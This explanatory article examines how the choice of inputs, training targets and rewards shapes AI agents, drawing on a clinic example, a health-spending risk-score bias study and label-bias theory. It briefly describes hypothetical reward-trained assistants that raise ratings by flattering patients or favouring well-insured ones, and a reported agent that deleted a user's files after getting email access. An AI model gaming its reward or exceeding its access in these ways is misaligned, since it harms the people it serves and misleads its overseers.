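# Choosing what data an AI agent may see: how inputs, training targets and reward signals shape its behaviour

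## What does an AI system observe, and who decides?

An AI system acts on the data it receives. A fraud detector reads card transactions, a tutoring program reads answers to exercises, and a scheduling assistant reads a calendar. In each case, somebody chose those sources, and somebody chose the number that the developers or the training software use to measure how well the system is doing. Both choices affect how the system treats the people it serves, though how large the effects are and how they arise are disputed.

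A data stream is any source of information that a system could read, such as laboratory results, login records or a mailbox. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use and decides which streams to connect. "Agent" is harder to define. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, identifies agents by four properties rather than choosing among the existing definitions. The system must work with little human oversight, pursue high-level goals over several steps, change things in the world through software tools, and handle loosely worded instructions on a range of tasks.

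Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a score, use the word "agent" more loosely, for anything that receives observations, takes actions and collects rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents built on language models in the same way. The agent acts, and its environment returns a reward and an observation, usually text such as a file's contents or an error message. The designer chooses what the agent observes separately from what earns the reward, and can get one right and the other wrong.

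### A clinic and its seven streams

An imaginary clinic is about to install a care-management assistant. Care management means calling, writing to and scheduling patients with long-term illnesses so that fewer of them end up in hospital. The assistant would pick the patients a nurse should phone this week, draft replies to messages and book follow-up visits. The clinic could connect it to diagnoses, lab results, past spending, missed appointments, insurance type, patient messages and satisfaction ratings.

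The clinic cares about how ill its patients are and whether they get better, but none of the seven streams records this true outcome. A diagnosis enters the file only after a doctor has examined the patient, and a lab result only after someone has ordered the test. Spending depends on what care the patient could reach and pay for. Each stream is at best a proxy, a recorded quantity that people use in place of the true outcome.

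*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, gives the usual reason for settling for proxies. For most non-trivial tasks, it is hard to define and measure what people want, so designers measure something easier and accept that it is imperfect. Games are an exception, because a program can compute who won a chess match, and winning is exactly what the designer had in mind. Medicine has no such clear measure, and one health algorithm went wrong by using past spending as a measure of medical need.

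### One stream, four roles

Suppose the clinic texts the patient after every contact to ask for a rating from one to five stars. The clinic can use these ratings in four ways.

It can let the assistant read the ratings when making a decision. The ratings are then a decision input, which people who build prediction models call a feature. For example, if a patient gives two stars after three phone calls in a week and adds that she prefers letters, the assistant switches to letters, using the rating as a fact about her, just as it uses her address.

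The clinic can instead train a model to predict the ratings from the other six streams, and tell the nurse to phone the patients with the lowest predicted scores. The rating is now the training target, or label, which is the recorded quantity the model learns to predict. The nurse gets a list of people who are likely to be displeased. Some are very ill, and others could not find a parking space. A man with failing kidneys who gives five stars out of politeness drops to the bottom of the list. The model may predict ratings very accurately, and connecting more data would only improve those predictions.

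A third use is as a reward signal, the number or approval that training pushes an agent to increase. Suppose a patient with a viral cold asks for antibiotics. A reply that promises to request them earns five stars, and a reply explaining that they will not help earns three. Over thousands of exchanges, training strengthens whatever behaviour came before the higher scores. A model trained only to predict ratings is not rewarded for raising them, but an agent rewarded for high ratings can raise them by arranging better care, but also by flattering people or choosing a good moment to send the survey.

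The clinic can instead keep the ratings from the assistant and give them to a quality manager. The ratings are then audit data, which is information for the people who check the system. If ratings from Spanish-speaking patients fall in the month after the clinic starts using the assistant, the manager has a reason to investigate.

The patients and their star ratings are the same in each case, and only the role of the ratings changes. A deployer can easily make the mistake of giving one data stream several roles at once. If the ratings both reward the assistant and inform the quality manager, the manager will see them rise but won't be able to tell whether care has improved or the assistant has become better at flattering patients.

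Kenton and colleagues discuss many of these issues as misspecification, a gap between what a designer intended and what the designer built. In reinforcement learning, they place the error in either the rewards or the observations. Their example of bad observations is a language agent that practises on simulated people and then does badly with real ones, whose quirks differ. In supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers, the error can be in the inputs or the labels. Auditing should be added to their list, because a clinic that uses a data stream for training may no longer be able to use it as a check.

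They also count the text that developers use for pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of web pages. The last word of a sentence serves as the label and the words before it as the input, so errors and prejudices in the text pass into the model. This decision differs from the clinic's because a few companies make it, over more documents than they could inspect themselves. A deployer takes the resulting model as given and chooses what the system reads in use and what scores it during training for a particular task.

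### Developer, deployer, user

At the clinic, at least three parties share the choice. The developer decided what to reward long before the clinic saw the product, and also decides which connections the product supports. The clinic chooses among those connections and may commission further training on its own records. Patients decide what to put in a message and whether to answer the survey, but they probably never see the list of streams that carry their data.

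These distinctions are less clear in commercial practice. OpenAI says that each deployment of Presence, its agent product for businesses, starts with a specific job, and that the agent receives only the knowledge and system access the job requires. The customer sets the policies on what the agent may do and when a person takes over. But OpenAI also helps the customer connect the systems, and after launch OpenAI's coding tool uses records of real sessions to propose changes to the agent, which the customer must approve.

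Some of these choices are made by default. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, the company's personal agents, called dots, became available on 18 November 2026 in eligible enterprise, education and healthcare workspaces unless an administrator opted out. In an eligible hospital workspace, staff could therefore each create a dot if the administrator did nothing. What such an assistant can reach depends on further settings. For Gmail, Calendar and Drive, OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* lists the permissions on the user's Google account and the workspace's settings.

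A stream can also change roles after someone connects it. OpenAI does not train its models on business, enterprise or education workspace data by default. On personal plans, the "Improve the model for everyone" setting controls whether eligible conversation content is used for training, with exclusions for some connected sources. The assistant may also store what it reads as memory and use it in later conversations. A person who connects an account to get one question answered may therefore also be allowing its content to be used in training or in later conversations.

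Such decisions used to fall mostly to organisations with technical staff, but now they fall to anyone with a phone. In September 2026, Meta launched a personal agent called Muse. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that people choose which apps Muse connects to and how much access it gets, such as whether it can only read their mail or also send it. They can disconnect a service at any time and opt out of having their interactions train Meta's models.

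OpenAI announced dots the same month. Fried (2026) reported in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* that the user gives a dot a goal and sets boundaries on what it may do alone. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes an always-on agent that works across whatever apps the user chooses to connect, and the Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (OpenAI, 2026), puts the number of available apps above 4,000. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. In one everyday use described in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The dot can do this only if it can read some record of the purchase.

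Users often get only coarse controls over what an agent sees, since access to a mailbox covers bank letters and medical results as well as receipts. Bell's *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (2026) describes an alternative in which the user gives the agent its own address and forwards it selected messages, keeping the rest of the inbox closed to it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* advises users of that earlier agent to enable only the apps the current task needs and to avoid requests like "Check my email and handle everything." Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) illustrates the risk with the case of Summer Yue, a Meta employee who reported that an agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw deleted files from her computer after she had given it access to her email.

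These controls let users limit what an agent reads and what it does without asking and, with Muse, choose whether their interactions go into training. The developer still decides what that training rewards. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) object to this arrangement in *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*. They argue that most personalised systems let the platform set the objective and decide how data is used, when the person being modelled could define success and control access. Their prototype has had only one user, over six months, so there is very little evidence for the proposal so far. Deployers will often find no public information about what the developer chose. Staufer and colleagues found none for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index.

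### Do these choices shape what a system pursues?

One answer is that they do, and that whoever picks the inputs, the target and the reward goes a long way towards settling whose interests the system serves. Notation from Talebirad and colleagues makes the argument compact. Write *H* for everything the system has received so far and *A* for its action. The system follows a policy π, a rule that turns the one into the other:

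*A* = π(*H*)

Let *R* be the user's immediate rating of the action, and *U* the user's considered judgement, perhaps months later, of whether it did any good. Training on ratings adjusts π so that *R* goes up on average. It does not use *U*, because nobody has it yet. At the clinic, *R* is the star rating and *U* is closer to the state of the patient's kidneys next year. When *R* rises and *U* does not, this is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people cared about once they optimise it. On this account, the system learns to do what scores well, using whatever it can discover from its inputs, and the deployer's good intentions affect its behaviour only to the extent that somebody has turned them into data.

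The ordinary view is less worried, and it has a good deal going for it. Data are neutral: a missed appointment is a fact whether or not anyone connects it to a computer. A competent system gives weight to what helps and ignores the rest, much as a good doctor can leaf past the insurance page of a file without becoming a worse doctor. Withholding data, on the other hand, has an obvious price. An assistant without lab results cannot notice that a patient's kidney function is falling, however clever it is. Talebirad and colleagues state this as an inequality, in which *S* is the person's actual situation and *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another:

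*I*(*S*; *A*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *H*)

The system can act only on what its history contains about the person, and a better model does not add facts to that history. Even Privacy International, a campaigning group, accepts in its critical piece *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* that assistants become more useful when they can reach more and better data. A theorem in decision theory also shows that, under certain conditions, more information never hurts. So on the ordinary view, the way to fix an assistant that behaves badly is to correct its goal and leave the data alone.

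The inequality gives only an upper bound, though. Talebirad and colleagues point out that an action can closely reflect a person's situation without helping them. An advertisement aimed at someone's weak moment would be an example.

Much of the disagreement is about what data a model "needs", which depends on what it is trained to predict. Once the lab results are in, insurance type probably adds little about whether a patient's diabetes is getting worse, but it may add a lot about what the patient will cost next year. A model that predicts illness would therefore largely disregard insurance type, while one that predicts spending would rely on it. Since each model ignores what it does not need, a defender of the ordinary view can fairly reply that the fault lies in the target, not the inputs. That reply may not cover agents that learn from reward. An assistant that is rewarded based on ratings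 and can read each patient's old messages could work out who responds to flattery. Without the messages, it would have to treat everyone much alike.

A system may also ignore information that would help it. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) simulated a dish in which tiny controllers steered a body towards food. Controllers that stayed near the food lasted longer and left more copies. In one version, the surviving controllers settled on a constant backward push that made no use of the sensors. This worked well enough for them to survive, although a hand-built controller that used the sensors performed better. In another version, which made the rough guidance towards the food out of date, the survivors came to use a local food signal, and the share of time near the food rose from about 3% to between 68% and 86%. These results come from a simulated microbe, so they are weak evidence about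 how a system would behave in a clinic.

The two views predict different results from an ablation test, in which the clinic would run the assistant twice on the same patients with the same target, once with insurance type connected and once without. If the ordinary view is right, the extra stream should leave the nurse's call list as it was or improve it by the clinic's own standard of who is most ill. If the rival view is right, some streams will make the list worse by that standard even while the assistant's score goes up.

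## What went wrong when health spending stood for medical need?

Hospitals and insurers in the United States were using algorithms to pick patients for care management well before AI agents were available. By industry estimates, health systems applied commercial algorithms of this type to roughly 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had access to one of the most widely used algorithms, including its inputs and training target, and to the medical records of the people it ranked. Outside researchers rarely get such access.

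Care-management programmes pay for dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments, so health systems cannot offer them to everyone. Ideally, they would choose the patients who would benefit most, but that requires estimating how each patient would fare with and without the help. Instead, they assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The developer of this algorithm used a patient's total medical spending in the coming year as a proxy for need, and the risk score was a prediction of that spending.

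The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, it sent the case to their primary care doctor, who received some background information and considered whether the programme would help.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

The main sample consisted of 6,079 insured primary care patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White and no other race, observed between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but it did not use race.

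Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients who had the same score. Write *R* for the score and *Y* for some outcome in the following year. The score is free of bias, in their sense, if the average outcome at each score is the same for White patients (*W*) and Black patients (*B*):

E[*Y* | *R*, *W*] = E[*Y* | *R*, *B*]

This tests calibration across groups, and the result depends on which outcome the tester uses as *Y*. The researchers first used the number of active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

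A count of conditions depends on what doctors have diagnosed, so the researchers also checked laboratory results and blood pressure readings, and found the same pattern. Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients with the same score. The difference in HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points. Based on earlier diabetes research, a difference of that size implies a 30% difference in mortality.

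The researchers ran a simulation to see how this affected access to the programme. They took a White patient just above the cut-off and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

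The 46.5% figure is better read as a measure of how unequal the two groups were at the cut-off than as a forecast of what a better algorithm would do. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm knows in advance, and it only replaced White patients with Black ones rather than ranking everyone by illness. When the researchers trained a model to predict chronic conditions, Black patients made up 26.7% of its highest-risk group, which is still a large change.

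### Why a check against spending found nothing

The researchers then used spending as *Y*, and the disparity nearly vanished. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm predicted spending, as its developer had trained it to do, about equally well for both groups.

Both results hold because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year on average. The gap was $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

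A simplified model shows how this turns into a biased score. Suppose that yearly spending *C* rises by an amount *a* with each chronic condition, that *H* is the number of conditions, and that spending is lower by a fixed amount *d* for Black patients:

*C* = *aH* for White patients, and *C* = *aH* − *d* for Black patients

A perfect predictor of spending gives two people the same score when they have the same *C*. Setting the two expressions equal gives

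*H*(Black) − *H*(White) = *d*/*a*

If *d* is $1,801 and each condition adds $3,000, a Black patient needs 0.6 more conditions than a White patient to get the same score. The $3,000 is only for illustration, and the formula doesn't depend on it. The formula also has no term for prediction error, so better data or a better model would bring the score closer to *C*, but the gap in illness would remain.

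Leaving out race did not prevent this. The inputs included the previous year's costs and procedures, which probably already reflected the lower spending on Black patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues did not directly measure why less was spent on Black patients, but they point to two broad explanations in earlier research. Poorer patients have more trouble getting to a doctor, even with insurance, because of transport, work or child care. Race may also affect care directly, through discrimination or through distrust between patients and doctors. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors, those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

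Black patients made up 11.9% of the patient-years in the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off. An auditor who compared only those shares might also have missed the problem and concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients. Their share was higher above the cut-off because they were sicker, but it was still lower than their illness would have justified.

The doctors who reviewed referred patients corrected little of this. Of the people who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. If staff had enrolled patients at random from those with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. If they had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores, it would have been 26.9%.

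### Changing only the target

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on their own data, again without race. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted active chronic conditions. They trained the models on two thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest. The table shows what share of the whole population's costs and illness came from patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's predictions.

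| Training target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black share of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models look fairly similar by the usual measures of accuracy, yet the Black share of the selected group almost doubles between the top row and the bottom one. When the training target is conditions instead of costs, the selected group accounts for about a quarter less of total spending, which an insurer might care about. But it accounts for almost as much of the avoidable spending that care management can hope to reduce, 18.2% against 18.7%.

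The developer had sensible reasons for originally choosing to predict spending. These programmes exist partly to save money, spending is well recorded, and it rises with illness. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A company that followed this standard industry test would have had no reason to notice a problem.

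The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their analysis. When they shared the results, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. This is unusually good confirmation because the finding went against the company's interests.

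The researchers and the company then tested a fix together, keeping the sample, the predictors and the training process but replacing future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. They planned to build the improvement into a later version of the product, but the published result comes from an experiment, so it does not show that hospitals received a corrected score.

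### Was it the target or the inputs?

In these experiments, changing the target while keeping the same inputs removed most of the disparity. This supports the reply that a defender of the ordinary view would make, that the target was at fault and the data were fine.

In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on an artificial dataset that the 2019 team had released in place of the confidential records. They fitted two simple regression models that differed only in their target, which was cost for one and health for the other. After converting both models' outputs into predicted numbers of chronic conditions, they found that the cost model underestimated the number by about 0.60 more for Black patients than for White patients. The difference was 0.13 for the health model. Because the data are synthetic, this is a check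 on the reasoning, not a replication with new patients.

They also examined which patients the errors affected. The commercial score, converted in the same way, was almost exactly right on average, predicting 1.35 conditions per patient against 1.36 in the data. But it underestimated illness by 0.78 conditions in a group made up mostly of people with high blood pressure and many earlier diagnoses, and overestimated it among healthier people. About half of the Black patient-years were in the underestimated group, compared with a third of the White ones. Part of the racial gap therefore arose because the score underestimated illness in very sick people, whatever their race. The rest was between Black and White patients within the same group, and was largest among the sickest.

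The choice of target also affected men and women differently. The regression model trained on costs overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, while the one trained on health showed no such difference. A clinic that changed its target to help Black patients could also shift places between other groups without noticing.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) supports much the same advice about targets using a different method, the *AEquity* metric, which compares how well data represent different groups. Among high-risk patients, the metric differed sharply between Black and White patients when the target was total costs or avoidable costs, but the difference was not statistically detectable when the target was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, racial differences remained with every target.

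The inputs may still have contributed to the harm, for two reasons. First, none of these experiments removed a data stream, so they can't show whether the cost model would have done less harm with fewer streams, a question that a separate reanalysis of the same data takes up. Second, the better target shares some of the old one's weakness. A patient who cannot get to a doctor has low spending but also fewer diagnoses, so a model trained on diagnoses will underestimate how ill she is. Modenesi and colleagues point out that an audit against a recorded outcome cannot detect bias in that outcome. Their own audit worked only because the data included a measure closer to health than spending was. The small gap that remained after the change of target is therefore a gap in recorded illness, and the gap in actual illness could be larger.

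### Asking patients about pain

In 2021, two of the 2019 researchers, Mullainathan and Obermeyer, published a study with three colleagues in which the better target came from the patients themselves. They studied osteoarthritis of the knee, a wearing of the joint. Radiologists grade its severity from X-rays on a scale from 0 to 4, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same X-ray grade. One common explanation is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, such as from stress.

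The researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays to predict the pain score each patient had reported, and tested it on 11,320 X-rays from other patients. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse than those of other patients. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced that difference by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. The X-rays apparently contained signs of painful damage that the standard grade missed.

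This could affect treatment, because patients with higher grades are more likely to have knee surgery. In a simulation, replacing the grade with the network's score raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery from 11% to 22%. Nobody tested whether surgery would have helped those patients.

The comparison is less clean than the one with health costs because it is between a network and human graders, so the target is not the only difference. But the researchers also trained the same kind of network to predict the radiologists' grades, and it reproduced them closely, so it would probably have missed the signs of damage that the radiologists missed.

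A good target is also less useful if the training examples leave out the people whom the old measure served badly. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training set, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial disparity as the radiologists' grade did. With training sets of the same size that included Black patients, it explained 4.9 times as much on average.

A network trained to predict pain from knee X-rays might be recognising something about the clinic or its equipment. Dartmouth Health describes later work on the same collection of X-rays, in which models could "predict" whether people avoided beer or refried beans, a medically absurd result. Such models pick up incidental patterns in the images, a problem called shortcut learning. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) warn about the same problem in models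 that predict patients' outcomes from X-rays.

The 2021 team had partly anticipated this. They trained the network on images from four of the five study sites and tested it on the fifth, for each site in turn. The network then explained 31% of the racial disparity, down from 43%, while the radiologists' grade explained 7%. Some of the original 43% may therefore have depended on the particular sites, but most of the network's advantage over the grade remained.

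### Risk scores since 2019

Scores trained to predict cost or use of care remain common. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* that care-management programmes in Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, typically choose patients by predicted cost or predicted emergency and hospital visits.

Training a model on the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays may not produce the same bias as training it on total cost. In the 2019 experiments, the model trained on emergency and hospital costs selected a group that was 21.0% Black, halfway between the results for total cost and for chronic conditions. Black patients in that hospital made more emergency visits and fewer outpatient visits than White patients, so a target based on emergencies would capture more of their illness, though it would still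 miss people who are ill and stay at home.

Sheth and colleagues object to both targets for a different reason. The programme is meant to help patients, and need is only a stand-in for how much it would help them. A comatose patient on a ventilator will cost a great deal next year, but a phone call from a nurse won't help. Someone who has just started insulin and had a prescription refused may cost less and benefit much more. Obermeyer and colleagues had noted in 2019 that they were assuming the patients with the greatest need would benefit most, but they kept the assumption.

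To test the alternative, the researchers followed 9,266 Medicaid patients of clinics in Washington State. At first every clinic ranked patients by their predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. In September 2024 some clinics switched to ranking them by how much a model predicted care management would reduce that risk. Unlike the 2019 algorithm, this model used race as an input. The two methods produced very different lists of patients to call, and their top thirds had only 20.4% of patients in common. Clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months than the other clinics, against the researchers' expected rate of 187.5.

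That would mean the new ranking roughly halved acute care, a remarkable effect for a change in the order of a call list. There are good reasons to doubt its size. The clinics were not randomly assigned, and every author but one works for Waymark, the company that ran the programme and could profit from the algorithm. The reported reductions are also hard to reconcile. Only about 31% of the patients had any contact with the programme, and the reported reduction among them was 208.4 visits. If the ranking worked only through those patients, the reduction across everyone should have been about 64, not 92.

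The study found no clear difference in benefit between racial groups, though its estimates for each group were imprecise. It also measured benefit only in emergency visits and hospital stays, so it could not detect improvements or failures that did not affect either. The new ranking only reordered patients whom the old score had placed in the top 30% for risk, so a seriously ill patient who rarely went to hospital could still be left out.

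## When does extra information make decisions worse?

It is unclear whether a model trained on spending would do less harm if it received less data. Decision theory gives a reason to doubt it, because under certain conditions free information never makes a decision worse on average. But a system trained on a proxy, such as spending, doesn't meet one of those conditions, and for prediction models we can work out the consequences exactly.

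### A nurse, a phone call and a free blood test

The best-known proof that free information cannot hurt comes from a short 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out the proof and finds the same idea in the philosopher Frank Ramsey's unpublished notes from the 1920s. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds another early version in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

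To see how the proof works, suppose a nurse at the clinic must decide whether to phone a patient who has a 30% chance of getting worse. The clinic values a call to a worsening patient at 10 points, a call to a stable patient at −2 because it wastes time, and no call at 0. With no other information, the nurse should phone, since the expected value of calling is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6, which is more than 0.

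Suppose there is also a free blood test that is right 80% of the time. The 1.6 points are then the sum of 0.24 × 10 − 0.14 × 2 = 2.12 from cases with a bad result and 0.06 × 10 − 0.56 × 2 = −0.52 from cases with a good result. A nurse who has seen the result can phone only after a bad one, which gives 2.12 points instead of 1.6.

In general, write *g*(*k*, *j*) for what action *j* contributes to the expected value through the cases where the result is *k*. Then

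max over *j* of Σₖ *g*(*k*, *j*) ≤ Σₖ max over *j* of *g*(*k*, *j*)

The left side is the value of choosing one action for all results, and the right side is the value of choosing the best action for each result. The right side can't be smaller, because someone who chooses separately for each result can still choose the same action every time.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used a similar idea to compare sources of information. He called source *a* more informative than source *b* if, whatever actions are available, a person who sees *a* can achieve any expected losses achievable with *b*. Many pairs of sources cannot be ranked this way. For example, lab results may be better for deciding on treatment, while missed appointments may be better for deciding when to phone. But a system's existing streams plus a new one always rank at least as high as the existing streams alone,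 because the decision-maker can ignore the new one. This is the strongest argument for connecting every available stream.

Skyrms lists what the proof assumes. The observation must cost nothing and must not change the situation. Lighting a match to check that it is dry, as Costello does in a film, breaks the second condition because it uses up the match. The decision-maker must also update beliefs correctly and then choose the action with the highest expected value. Skyrms's example of someone who violates this last assumption is a "compulsive loser" who interprets the evidence perfectly but then picks the worst action available, and so would be better off knowing less.

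An assistant that pursues a proxy for its objective is a milder case. It may interpret the evidence correctly, but it picks the action that is best by the wrong measure. Suppose the assistant now decides whom to phone, and its reward is revenue. A call earns 3 points if the patient has generous insurance and loses 1 point if not. Half the patients have generous insurance, and insurance type is unrelated to who is getting worse. If the assistant cannot see insurance type, the average call earns 1 point, so it phones everyone, and the clinic gets its 1.6 points of health benefit per patient. If it can see insurance type, it phones only the patients with generous insurance. Its reward rises from 1 point per patient to 1.5, while the clinic's benefit falls from 1.6 to 0.8.

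Good's theorem still holds in this example, but only for the assistant's reward.

Economists study the same situation with a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it but has different preferences. *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) gives a small example in which the principal's payoff is about 0.71 if the agent knows nothing and 0 if the agent is fully informed.

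The loss is not inevitable, however. In a model from *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024), a better-informed agent can lower the principal's payoff from delegating only if both sides favour the principal's preferred action before the agent gets its information, and the information goes from not very useful to moderately useful. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, prove that handing an agent every decision makes sense only if its values match the principal's almost perfectly. For particular kinds of decision, a well-informed agent can be worth using even if its values differ somewhat, just as people hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay.

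Removing information does not generally fix a bad objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several things that compete for limited resources, and an agent whose objective omits at least one of them. Under the conditions the paper identifies, an agent that keeps optimising can leave the person arbitrarily worse off, because it takes resources away from whatever the objective omits. This result does not depend on giving the agent any new data.

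### When to leave an input out

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows when giving a model every available input makes its predictions worse. Many researchers favour this "kitchen sink" approach and rely on training to sort out which inputs are useful.

Let *Y* be the true outcome, such as illness, and *Y*′ the proxy that serves as the training target, such as spending. *X* stands for the inputs the model already has and *Z* for one that the deployer might add. The two possible models are

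*p* = E[*Y*′ | *X*]  and  *q* = E[*Y*′ | *X*, *Z*]

Each is the best possible prediction of the proxy from its inputs, so the result does not depend on too little training data or a badly fitted model. The question is which of them comes closer to *Y*. Using mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gap between prediction and outcome, the answer is

E[(*q* − *Y*)²] − E[(*p* − *Y*)²] = E[Var(*q* | *X*)] − 2E[Cov(*q*, *Y* | *X*)]

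If the right side is positive, adding *Z* makes the predictions of the true outcome worse.

To prove this, we expand both squares on the left. The E[*Y*²] terms cancel, leaving E[*q*²] − E[*p*²] − 2(E[*qY*] − E[*pY*]). Among people with the same *X*, the average of *q* is *p*, because *q* differs from *p* only in taking account of *Z*. So E[*q*²] − E[*p*²] is the average variance of *q* among people with the same *X*, and E[*qY*] − E[*pY*] is the average covariance of *q* and *Y* among them.

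The variance is never negative. It measures how much the new input changes the predictions, and it also equals the improvement in predicting the proxy. If those changes are unrelated to the true outcome, the covariance is zero and the model gets worse at predicting the true outcome, because it now gives different predictions for people who do not differ in that outcome. If the changes are negatively correlated with the true outcome, the model gets even worse.

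The condition is simpler when the model is linear in *Z*, so that *q* equals some function of *X* plus *cZ*. Adding *Z* is then sure to do harm if, among people with the same *X*, *Z* is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse. Adding *Z* also does harm if *Z* affects predictions of the proxy but is uncorrelated with the true outcome.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the formula gives a more precise rule. Let *t* be the slope of the true outcome on *Z* among people with the same *X*, as *c* is for the proxy. The right side of the formula then equals *c*(*c* − 2*t*) times the average variance of *Z* among those people. Adding *Z* therefore helps only if *t* has the same sign as *c* and is more than half as large. This means an input that is a real sign of illness can still do harm if it is a much stronger sign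 of spending.

Extra inputs don't cause this problem if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise. Suppose *Y*′ = *Y* + *S*, where *S* is independent of all the inputs. The best prediction of *Y*′ is then the best prediction of *Y* plus a constant, so more inputs help. If the clinic's spending records were wrong only because clerks sometimes mistyped an amount, the clinic could safely connect all its data. But if the errors depend on patients' access to care, they are label bias, and any input that reveals that access may do harm.

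### Adding access to care to the clinic's model

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the theorem with policing. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, its residents will have more arrests for the same behaviour. Their preprint, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, contains the full equations, which also work for the clinic with new labels. Let *Z* be a patient's access to care, *A*₀ and *A*₁ spending last year and next year, and *B*₀ and *B*₁ illness in the same two years:

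*B*₀ = β*Z* + *u*₀  and  *B*₁ = β*Z* + *u*₁

*A*₀ = α*Z* + γ*B*₀ + *v*₀  and  *A*₁ = α*Z* + γ*B*₁ + *v*₁

The *u* and *v* terms stand for everything else. The covariance of *u*₀ and *u*₁ is δ, because people who are ill one year tend to be ill the next. Every variable has mean 0 and variance 1, so predicting the average for everyone gives a mean squared error of 1.

Suppose that access has nothing to do with illness, so β = 0, and that α, γ and δ are all 0.4. Multiplying along the links between the variables gives their covariances:

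- access with spending in either year: α = 0.4
- last year's spending with next year's: α² + γ²δ = 0.224
- last year's spending with next year's illness: γδ = 0.16
- access with illness: 0

A model that predicts next year's spending from last year's alone uses *p* = 0.224*A*₀. A model that also has access uses *q* = *aA*₀ + *cZ*, where least squares requires

*a* + 0.4*c* = 0.224  and  0.4*a* + *c* = 0.4

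The solution is *a* = 0.076 and *c* = 0.370. With access as an input, the model puts most of the weight on access and little on past spending. Its error on spending falls from 0.950 to 0.835, so a developer who checked only the training target would conclude that the new stream was worth connecting.

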